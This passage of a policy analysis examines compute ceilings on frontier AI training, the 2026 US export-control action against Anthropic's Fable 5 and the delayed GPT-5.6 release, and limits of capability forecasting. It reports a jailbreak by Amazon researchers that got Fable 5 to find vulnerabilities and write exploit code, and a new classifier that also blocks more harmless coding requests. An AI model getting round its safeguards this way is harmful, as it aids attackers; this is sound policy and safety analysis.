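Part of the gap comes from different aims. Aguirre wants the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence and leaves lesser dangers to licences and liability. MIRI deliberately set its limit below the best existing models. Its paper *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. The paper compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response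 is to brake hard.

Miotti's own figure is harder to explain, because it rose a thousandfold between *Taking control* and *A Narrow Path* even though better algorithms were producing more capability from the same number of operations. The figure may reflect what governments would accept as much as what is dangerous.

### A fixed number or a banned ability

MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but it chose compute because a dangerous model may be impossible to contain by the time anyone can test it. Chips could also enforce a compute limit themselves. Aguirre describes hardware that performs only a licensed amount of computation and then stops until a regulator permits more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls a system of such controls a "Compute Pause Button". A chip could not enforce a ban on superintelligence this way, because it can count operations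 but cannot measure how intelligent the resulting model will be.

A fixed compute limit becomes outdated as algorithms improve. It is also somewhat arbitrary, but that is a weaker objection. In its comments on a draft California report about frontier models, LawAI points out that governments set speed limits even though nothing special separates 65 miles per hour from 66.

A ban on AI that surpasses human intelligence does not become outdated, since it would cover such a system whether it was trained with 10^22 FLOP or 10^28. But officials must be able to tell when a system has surpassed human intelligence. A model might beat every lawyer and chemist and still fail at planning a week's work, and ControlAI does not say whether that would count as surpassing people in general tasks. In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast interview, Miotti concedes that there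 is no science of measuring intelligence. *A Narrow Path* schedules work on one for its third phase, but its prohibition on superintelligence takes effect in the first.

Aguirre combines the two methods more sensibly. He argues that a ban needs definitions as precise as possible, while a regulator overseeing permitted systems can tolerate grey areas. He therefore uses a number to define the ban and leaves judgements about autonomy, generality and intelligence to the licensing of models below it. ControlAI's briefs do nearly the opposite, using a precise number to determine who must apply for a licence and their vaguest terms to define what nobody may build. The numerical limits in *A Narrow Path* largely fix this problem.

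Aguirre accepts that a compute cap would probably not prevent a dangerous human-level AI unless the cap was quite low, and that some powerful and dangerous systems might remain legal. His licences would have to deal with those systems, which brings back the problem of judging capability. Before training a model that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, a developer would need a national authority to approve its safety and security plan.

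*AI Breakout Time* suggests setting the limit by time instead. A government would choose a minimum period and keep permitted AI far enough from the danger zone that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least that long to reach it. This fits the purpose of a ceiling, which is to leave time to react. However, the government would have to estimate where the danger begins and how fast a secret project could move, and both estimates would be open to dispute. The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* provides some of the same benefit more simply, because any forbidden training run would take longer on a slow cluster.

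### Who can lower the number

All the plans in the table allow the ceiling to change. Under *Taking control*, MAGIC would update it as new techniques appeared, and the countries in the treaty would meet at least once a year to discuss it. ControlAI's briefs give an AI Safety Board the power to define the compute thresholds and the capabilities that matter for a licence. Such a national board could act without a new law, whereas S.2938 would require Congress to approve any new definition.

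A board that can lower a threshold can usually raise it too, and ControlAI's proposal includes nothing to prevent that. Under Aguirre's proposal, an international agency could lower the limit to make up for better algorithms, but could raise it only if that was safe, with something like provable guarantees as the standard. The Center's bill similarly made its permit rules easier to tighten than to loosen.

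Scher and colleagues also try to make their compute limit become outdated less quickly. Their treaty would restrict research into better AI algorithms, and inspectors would check that licensed runs used only methods from before the agreement. If this worked, 10^24 FLOP would produce roughly the same capability year after year. But it would require policing research as well as hardware, which is much more intrusive than limiting chips. MIRI also expected the treaty to take one or two years to come into force, and algorithms would keep improving until then.

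### The models that a ceiling would stop

A compute limit applies to harmless models as well as dangerous ones. A commenter on *On the Gladstone Report*, an online discussion of Gladstone AI's 2024 action plan, thought such limits would probably keep models from becoming useful enough to repay the planned investment in chips. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities".

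Miotti and Wasil reply that nearly all AI work uses far less than 10^24 FLOP. They cite cancer detection and trading algorithms as applications that do not depend on ever larger models. ControlAI similarly argues that "tool" or "narrow" AI could serve cancer research, economic growth and national security without the dangers of a general system.

This answer holds up well for the number of projects affected, but less well for the benefits lost. A single large general-purpose model can write software, translate and help with research for millions of people, and the next one might do these things better without being dangerous. The answer has also become weaker for the lowest ceilings. Miotti and Wasil described 10^24 FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT, but by 2025 two models whose weights anyone could download, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, had been trained with four or five times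 as much compute.

Exceptions could reduce the loss. *Article IV* of a version of the MIRI treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lets the governing council allow larger runs by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. People could also keep using any model trained before the agreement, however large, and adapt it with up to 10^23 FLOP of further training. But nobody could lawfully train a larger general successor to the best of these models.

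MIRI's main reply is that the risk justifies the loss. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that societies demand strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Anyone who accepts their estimate and agrees that no milder rule would reduce the danger enough has a strong reason to accept the ceiling. The delay to cures and inventions will matter more to people who think the risk is far smaller or that good safeguards could control it.

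The length of the delay depends on when the limit ends. *A Narrow Path* aims at 20 years or more, and Scher and colleagues expect that their limit might last for decades. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed initial period. After that period, a new organisation founded at its start would specify the conditions for relaxing the limits. This would guarantee a minimum pause, but a company or a patient waiting for the next model still wouldn't know when the limits would end.

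## How the US government controlled model releases in 2026

Congress passed no licensing law, but in June 2026 the US government used an export-control letter to force an Anthropic frontier model off the market and an informal request to delay the launch of an OpenAI one. Both companies had finished training their models before the government acted.

### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains that hospitals, banks and utilities could use such a model to find and patch flaws in their systems, and that attackers could use it to break in. The Trump administration had promised to leave AI developers alone, but it began work on some form of oversight after the announcement.

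The White House took weeks to decide how strict to be. A May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other outsiders got it, and some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. He had reportedly heard from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). On 2 June he signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, which allows 30 days.

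The order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up this procedure:

1. The government develops a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still developing will count.
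3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Public release comes after these steps, and the order does not specify how long the partners may have exclusive access to the model. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered model.

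Each step is voluntary. Nothing in the section on frontier models may be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause covers the development of models as well as their release, so the section does not authorize a mandatory training licence either.

But the clause only declines to authorise a licence and does not forbid one. It applies only to its own section of the order, and a later section preserves whatever powers agencies already hold under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to stop an agency that found a licensing power elsewhere in federal law. Ten days later, the Commerce Department found such a power.

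### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It announced the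 shutdown the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. One is a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep goods away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

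Both grounds look weak for this purpose. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using them to require a licence for every foreigner regardless of country. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that as a release of technology. The government could reply that a foreign rival might train its own model on Fable's answers. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June to have the letter set aside.

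#### The stated reason

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others with the report could repeat the test.

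Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the government's main public defence of the letter at a House hearing in July. He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of ...", according to S&P Global (2026), and that CAISI, the department's testing unit, handles such assessments. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, though they review ordinary licence applications, and said the law did not require them to.

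Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that Lutnick's letter had treated as inadequate, which makes the episode harder to understand.

#### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5, and the permission covered foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off.

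Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

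A stricter Secretary could have used the same controls to impose something close to a cap on capability. Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If the government had insisted on a standard that no developer could meet, the capability of models on sale would have stayed roughly the same. Instead, the government accepted a better classifier, and Fable 5 returned with the same underlying model.

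### OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-5.6

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

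OpenAI complied on 26 June. About 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear customers first. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. But the company also gave its own reason for a phased release, which was that its tests could not capture every way someone might misuse the model.

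CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had approved the release. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the open launch Altman had planned for 26 June.

A White House official denied that the government had approved the release of GPT-5.6, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointing to the disclaimer in the June order. Legally, that seems right, because nothing obliged OpenAI to wait. But the administration had shut down a competitor's model two weeks before OpenAI's preview. According to S&P Global, Kessler said at the July hearing that developers now know his bureau can restrict their models if they ignore the order's process. Few companies would treat a request made in those circumstances as optional.

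### The unpublished framework of August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the order's 1 August deadline. It would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the framework the next day with a larger group of companies, including Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that those companies agreed to the arrangement.

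What outsiders know of the contents comes mostly from people at the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the framework gives these details:

- The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It clearly defines neither condition.
- During the 30-day review, models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on staff access and detailed logs of who used them.
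- Officials from several offices would take part, with no single agency in charge.
- Open models are exempt, and nothing in the framework should be read as restricting them after release.

The exemption for open models is odd as a security measure. Nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, so a check before release would be more useful for open models than for closed ones. However, the exemption spares small developers a review they might struggle to afford.

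A company outside the meetings may also not know whether its next model is covered, because the government shares the threshold only as it sees fit. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework's text. The White House had not done so by 13 October, when Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it allows developers to share models with foreign governments.

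### Why the restrictions did not reach training

Lutnick's letter ended public access to a model within hours. By comparison, S.5616, the Romney group's 2024 bill, would have allowed 90 days for a first review. The letter worked so fast because one company controlled all access to the model and chose to obey at once.

The letter did very little to limit capability, though. Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos 5, and its American employees could still lawfully use the model, including for research on a successor. The request to OpenAI was about which customers could have GPT-5.6. Neither company needed permission to start its next training run.

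The August framework may have moved the government's checks even later. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing at that stage makes sense for finding jailbreaks, since testers need to see the safeguards that customers will face, but it can't help decide whether a developer should have trained the model. Under the order, a developer can ask about a model still in development, but the answer only determines whether the model is covered.

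Export law could restrict training indirectly, through a developer's staff. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of Lutnick's letter, companies might need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain their AI systems. The legal argument would be stronger for these employees than it was for Fable's customers, because giving someone the weights probably does count as releasing technology, as Harvard Law Review's essay accepts. A developer that relied on foreign researchers could find it hard to train a frontier model without them, but it could still continue with American staff, so the licence requirement would hinder training without capping capability.

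### The security case and the critics

The administration's case is based on what these models can do. The House Republican Policy Committee's briefing paper *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) warns of AI that finds unknown vulnerabilities, writes working exploits and carries out complex cyber operations "with minimal human input". If safeguards on such a model fail, attackers may do serious damage before anyone notices, so checking the safeguards is worth a delay of two or three weeks. The argument is stronger for GPT-5.6, which the government tested before launch, than for Fable 5, which Anthropic, the government and other outside groups had already tested for weeks.

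The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, is one of the harshest critics, but it accepts part of this case. Its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The paper objects to how much unchecked power the president gained. The White House now decides in near-total secrecy which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else may have it.

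The Center gives two hypothetical examples of how a president could abuse that power. He could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, giving it the newest models before the Democrats. Or he could hold back one company's model while letting a rival in which his family had invested release its own. Under secret rules, the public might never find out about such abuse.

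Critics have a more concrete reason to suspect favouritism or retaliation. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that designation an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute influenced the export controls. The request to OpenAI two weeks later somewhat supports their denial, although OpenAI was not threatened with prosecution.

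The libertarian Cato Institute opposes any system of prior approval for AI, but Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, considers informal approval worse in some ways than an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration. An agency set up by Congress would have to tie its decisions to specific risks, publish its reasons and hear appeals. Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get its models back, and nobody outside those talks knows why the government considered Fable 5 too dangerous and later safe enough.

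Londoño and the Center for American Progress both want a way to challenge these decisions. An Anthropic customer was able to sue, but it filed 11 days after the letter, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after that. Short restrictions can often end before a judge decides whether they were lawful.

The Brennan Center asks what happens if the 30 days run out before the tests are done, or if the government and the developer disagree about the results. Officially, the developer may release the model anyway, but after June it would have reason to fear the consequences. The Brennan Center also worries about the influence of people close to the president, citing press reports that Sacks helped to delay the order in May and dropped his opposition once the review period fell from 90 days to 30. Developers who have donated to Trump could try the same approach to get a quick clearance.

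### What Congress proposed

Members of both parties questioned the use of export controls. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. In August, Senate Democrats called the administration's approach "unpredictable" (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

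Three proposals could give Congress more say over frontier models, and they differ in how far they reach into training.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is a discussion draft, circulated for comment before a bill is introduced. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a framework for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. It appears to be the bipartisan draft that the law firm Pillsbury dates to the same week as the June order, in which case it came out before the export controls. The draft Pillsbury describes would also temporarily override certain state AI laws. Developers could meet duties to disclose and test while training a model of any size, and neither the Research Service nor Pillsbury mentions a permit for training.

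The AI Kill Switch Act deals with emergencies. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overrule him. It names the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act as early attempts at some of these reforms. A kill switch ordinarily stops a system that already exists, so it could at most interrupt training, and a developer would not need permission to begin.

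Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act could restrict training, because its suspension orders for imminent catastrophic risks can cover a model's development. If the bill had been law in June, Lutnick could have acted just as quickly against Fable 5, and the 18 days of controls would have been within its 45-day limit on a provisional order. But if Anthropic had demanded a hearing, he would have had to show that the jailbreak threatened a catastrophe. He would probably have lost if weaker models could do the same things, as Anthropic found.

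The same test makes the FRONTIER Act a poor way to enforce a ceiling. Larkspur, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, could begin a run of any size without permission. To stop the run, the Secretary would need evidence that a half-trained model on Larkspur's own servers was about to cause a catastrophe. Enforcing a ceiling would require stopping the run much earlier, when the only evidence is a forecast of the model's capabilities.

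## Whether an agency can judge a model before it is trained

An agency that must decide before training begins can only judge a forecast of the model. Researchers can now forecast fairly accurately how well a future model will predict text, but they forecast its test scores less accurately. The dangerous abilities that a capability ceiling is meant to limit have recently advanced faster than the trends specialists had projected.

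### Forecasts of loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text, so lower is better. To forecast it, a developer trains a series of small models, plots their losses against their training compute and extends the curve. For MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the published curve is

loss = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C ÷ 10^22)^−0.177

where C is the training compute in FLOP. No amount of compute removes the first 0.696, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest by about a third.

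*Universal scaling law* (2026) tests a related method that forecasts the whole course of a training run. Its forecast for MAI-Base-2 was within 0.3% of the final loss. The forecast used smaller models and the first 3 of MAI-Base-2's 95 checkpoints (copies saved during training), all from the first 23% of the run. The developers of Delphi, a series of openly published research models, registered a forecast before their largest run, of 10^23 FLOP. That forecast used 1/300 of the run's compute and was within 0.2%, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*.

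An agency would still have to look at the small experiments behind an applicant's curve. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models with many combinations of training settings to see when a scaling law appears. With 4 combinations per model size they found no law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Most researchers never search that widely, so a curve that an applicant presents with confidence could rest on badly tuned models.

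An official could learn little about a model's danger from even a perfect forecast of its loss. If Microsoft's formula held at larger scales, a run of 10^26 FLOP would end with a loss of about 0.78 and one of 10^27 with about 0.75. The official could not tell from either figure whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also cites evidence that models with nearly the same loss can perform quite differently on actual tasks.

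### Forecasts of test scores

Test scores are harder to forecast because small models often score close to zero on a difficult test, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate to larger models. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a clever way around the zeros. They gave the small models help, for instance by showing them part of a worked solution, and measured how scores rose as the help increased. More help turned out to have much the same effect as more training compute, so they could fit both in one formula:

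score = S(a × log C + b × H + c)

In the formula, S is an S-shaped curve, C is training compute and H is the amount of help. The formula was fitted to small models with varying amounts of help, and H was then set to zero to predict how a large model would do unaided.

For Delphi, a new forecasting method used models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP to predict how well a model trained with a thousand times more compute would do on school-level maths problems. The large model solved 25.9% of them, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points of that. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, the new method had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard one.

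Even with that large improvement, a ceiling would need a wide safety margin. Suppose a law forbids any model that would score above 50% on a biology test, and the agency can forecast biology scores as accurately as van Adrichem and colleagues forecast maths scores. If errors are equally likely in either direction, a model with a forecast of 45.7% has about a one-in-four chance of exceeding the limit. With the standard method, the forecast would have to be 29% for the chance to be the same. An agency that wanted a lower risk would have to refuse many models that would have stayed below the limit.

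The method also needs correct solutions or a stronger model to supply the help. Examiners have those for maths problems but may not have them for an ability that no model or person has yet shown. The largest Delphi run also used a thousandth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in most US proposals.

Other recent results are encouraging within similar limits. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to forecast performance, with an average error of 1.99% over 66 tasks. The network ranked competing designs correctly by final performance 76.6% of the time. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that such forecasts were useful when the small models were trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute, but became unreliable when only smaller ones were available.

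Agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks, add another source of error. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 existing models. The best method started from a model's release date and had a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Predicting scores directly from training compute gave an error of about 12, so an agency that granted licences based on compute would be using a less accurate predictor. The same study shows that an agent's score also depends heavily on its tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, solved about 33% of a set of programming problems with a simple set-up and 62% with the best one publicly known. An agency judging a model before training would therefore have to anticipate software that other people will write afterwards.

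Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best agents would score 66% in January 2026 on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. They warned that this might be too low because they had ignored the growing use of extra computation when a model answers. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which came close to the highest possible score.

### Forecasts of dangerous abilities

Hacking is the dangerous ability with the best public record of forecasts and results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it calculated that this time was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute had revised the figure to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially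 exceeded both trends.

AISI does not present these trends as predictions, but a licensing agency would have had little other evidence. An official using the November figure would have expected models to complete tasks 2.8 times as long after a year. The February figure would have raised that estimate to 5.9 times, which was probably still too low.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen tests of hacking ability into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. An early checkpoint of the same model had been close to GPT-5.5, which was only about 3 months ahead. AISI saw a similar jump when it received a newer checkpoint, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

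Biology is harder because what matters is how much a model helps a person. Testing this properly means giving the model to some people but not others and comparing what they achieve. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that such trials can take months to plan, run and analyse, while new models appear week by week. It suggests forecasting how much a new model would help from trials of older models and from cheap tests, such as graduate-level biology exams. Developers have not shown that this works well enough to justify refusing a licence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes even the science of evaluating finished models as "not fully mature".

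### Compute as the measure of a ceiling

These difficulties make a ceiling in FLOP appealing, because an agency can check it by arithmetic before training starts. Such a ceiling limits capability only if the most that developers can get out of a given amount of compute stays fairly stable.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated that limit from the test results of about 7,000 models, defining it as the score that only the top 2% of models exceeded at each level of compute. On four of six tests, the limit barely moved from one period to the next. On a hard maths test it kept rising, so developers were getting better results from the same compute. The stable results support a compute ceiling, but the periods in the main comparison were mostly three months long, and the limit may still move a long way over the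 years a ceiling would have to last.

Most estimates over longer periods show that the compute needed for a given ability falls rapidly. If it falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a ceiling of C allows a model that would have needed C × g^t at the start. If g is 3, a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would after two years allow a model that would have needed 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

An estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year now looks too low. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives a median of about 10, but calls its method quite unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses an older estimate of 2 to 6, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress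 Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest central estimate of these sources.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10^26 ceiling admits after two years, in starting-year FLOP | Where the ceiling must be after two years to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3× | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10^28 | 10^24 |
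| 50× (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 2.5 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^22 |
| 60× (MIRI) | 3.6 × 10^29 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

At the best guess, the agency would have to cut its compute ceiling a hundredfold in two years, and would end up regulating universities as well as the few very rich companies it started with. The uncertainty is just as troublesome. If the agency assumed that the compute needed for a given capability fell twofold each year when it really fell tenfold, its ceiling would be 25 times too high after two years.

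#### Whether a ceiling would slow efficiency too

The table may overstate the problem for a ceiling set at the frontier. Estimates of efficiency mostly measure how little compute developers need to match an ability that a larger model already has, and under a ceiling nobody would have trained that larger model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that compute drives most of the progress at the frontier and that technical improvements have their largest effects below it.

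Some improvements also help only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023 to two such changes, one in the design of models and one in the balance between a model's size and its training data. If later improvements are similar, a limit on compute would also slow efficiency gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case, in which capabilities eventually stop rising once compute stops growing.

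There are two reasons not to rely on this. Ho points out that capabilities rose in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* itself suggests that developers with a fixed amount of compute might learn to make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. A fixed ceiling would probably slow progress at the frontier considerably without stopping it. The International AI Safety Report estimates that the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year. With a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, effective compute grows 50-fold a year. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate, a ceiling would remove only the fivefold part.

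Under a single compute threshold, two companies could also apply for identical runs of 10^26 FLOP and end up with models of very different capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that the compute developers need for the same capability varies by up to 61-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that, in the longer term, dangerous models could take so little compute to train that developers could use small clusters that nobody monitors.

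### Gaining capability without a larger run

When Heim and Koessler recommended compute in 2024 as a first filter for regulators, pre-training accounted for most of a model's cost and abilities. OpenAI's o1, released that September, weakened the connection between pre-training compute and ability. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, to train o1 to reason at length before replying. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that the much smaller o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at programming and mathematics, although its training compute was almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 1047.

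According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. On some tests, the move to reasoning models brought as large a gain as the move to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. An agency can count reinforcement learning towards total compute, as the European Commission does, but an operation used for it may add far more capability than one used for pre-training. A ceiling on total compute would then push developers towards whichever kind of training added the most capability per operation.

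Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, also reduces the compute needed for training. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Distillation works best for catching up with existing models because it requires a capable teacher. It is therefore a greater threat to a ceiling set below the best existing models, as MIRI's is, than to one set above them. Aguirre's proposal to count the teacher's compute would solve this in principle, but an inspector would have to find out where a developer's training data came from.

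A training licence also doesn't limit how much computation a model uses after training. AISI gives models at most 2.5 million tokens for each of its standard hacking tasks so that it can compare models over time. It allows up to 100 million in its simulated network attacks, and expects performance to improve with more. Two agencies with different token limits could therefore place the same model on opposite sides of a capability ceiling. The developer may not know how much a rich customer will one day spend on a single problem either.

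A developer could also divide a large run into smaller ones. Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer, may not exceed 10^26 FLOP in any run. It trains a model up to the limit, saves the weights and registers a new run that starts from them. After ten runs, the model has been trained with 10^27 FLOP in total. This is easy to prevent if the rule counts all the compute used to produce the starting weights, though inspectors would need a reliable record of each model's earlier training runs. It is much harder to write a rule for ten specialised models, each trained separately within the limit, that work together as one system. Adding up their compute would also catch ordinary products that combine several models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that powerful AI systems now commonly do this.

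A licensed model might discover a better design, which its developer might use to train a successor with far less compute. It is unclear whether any of the first model's compute should count towards the second's total, and the question matters more as AI takes over AI research. Counting it might eventually put nearly every future model over the ceiling, but if it is left out, the ceiling would not cover what may become the main source of progress.

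ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law published in August 2026, accepts 10^26 FLOP as an "imperfect proxy" for capability. ARI would have the regulator review the figure on a fixed cycle and in time adopt a definition based on capabilities. That is reasonable for ARI's purpose of deciding which companies the rules cover. An outdated threshold would let some developers escape scrutiny until the next review, but if a cap on capability is outdated, someone may already have trained the model it was meant to prevent by the time the regulator reviews it.

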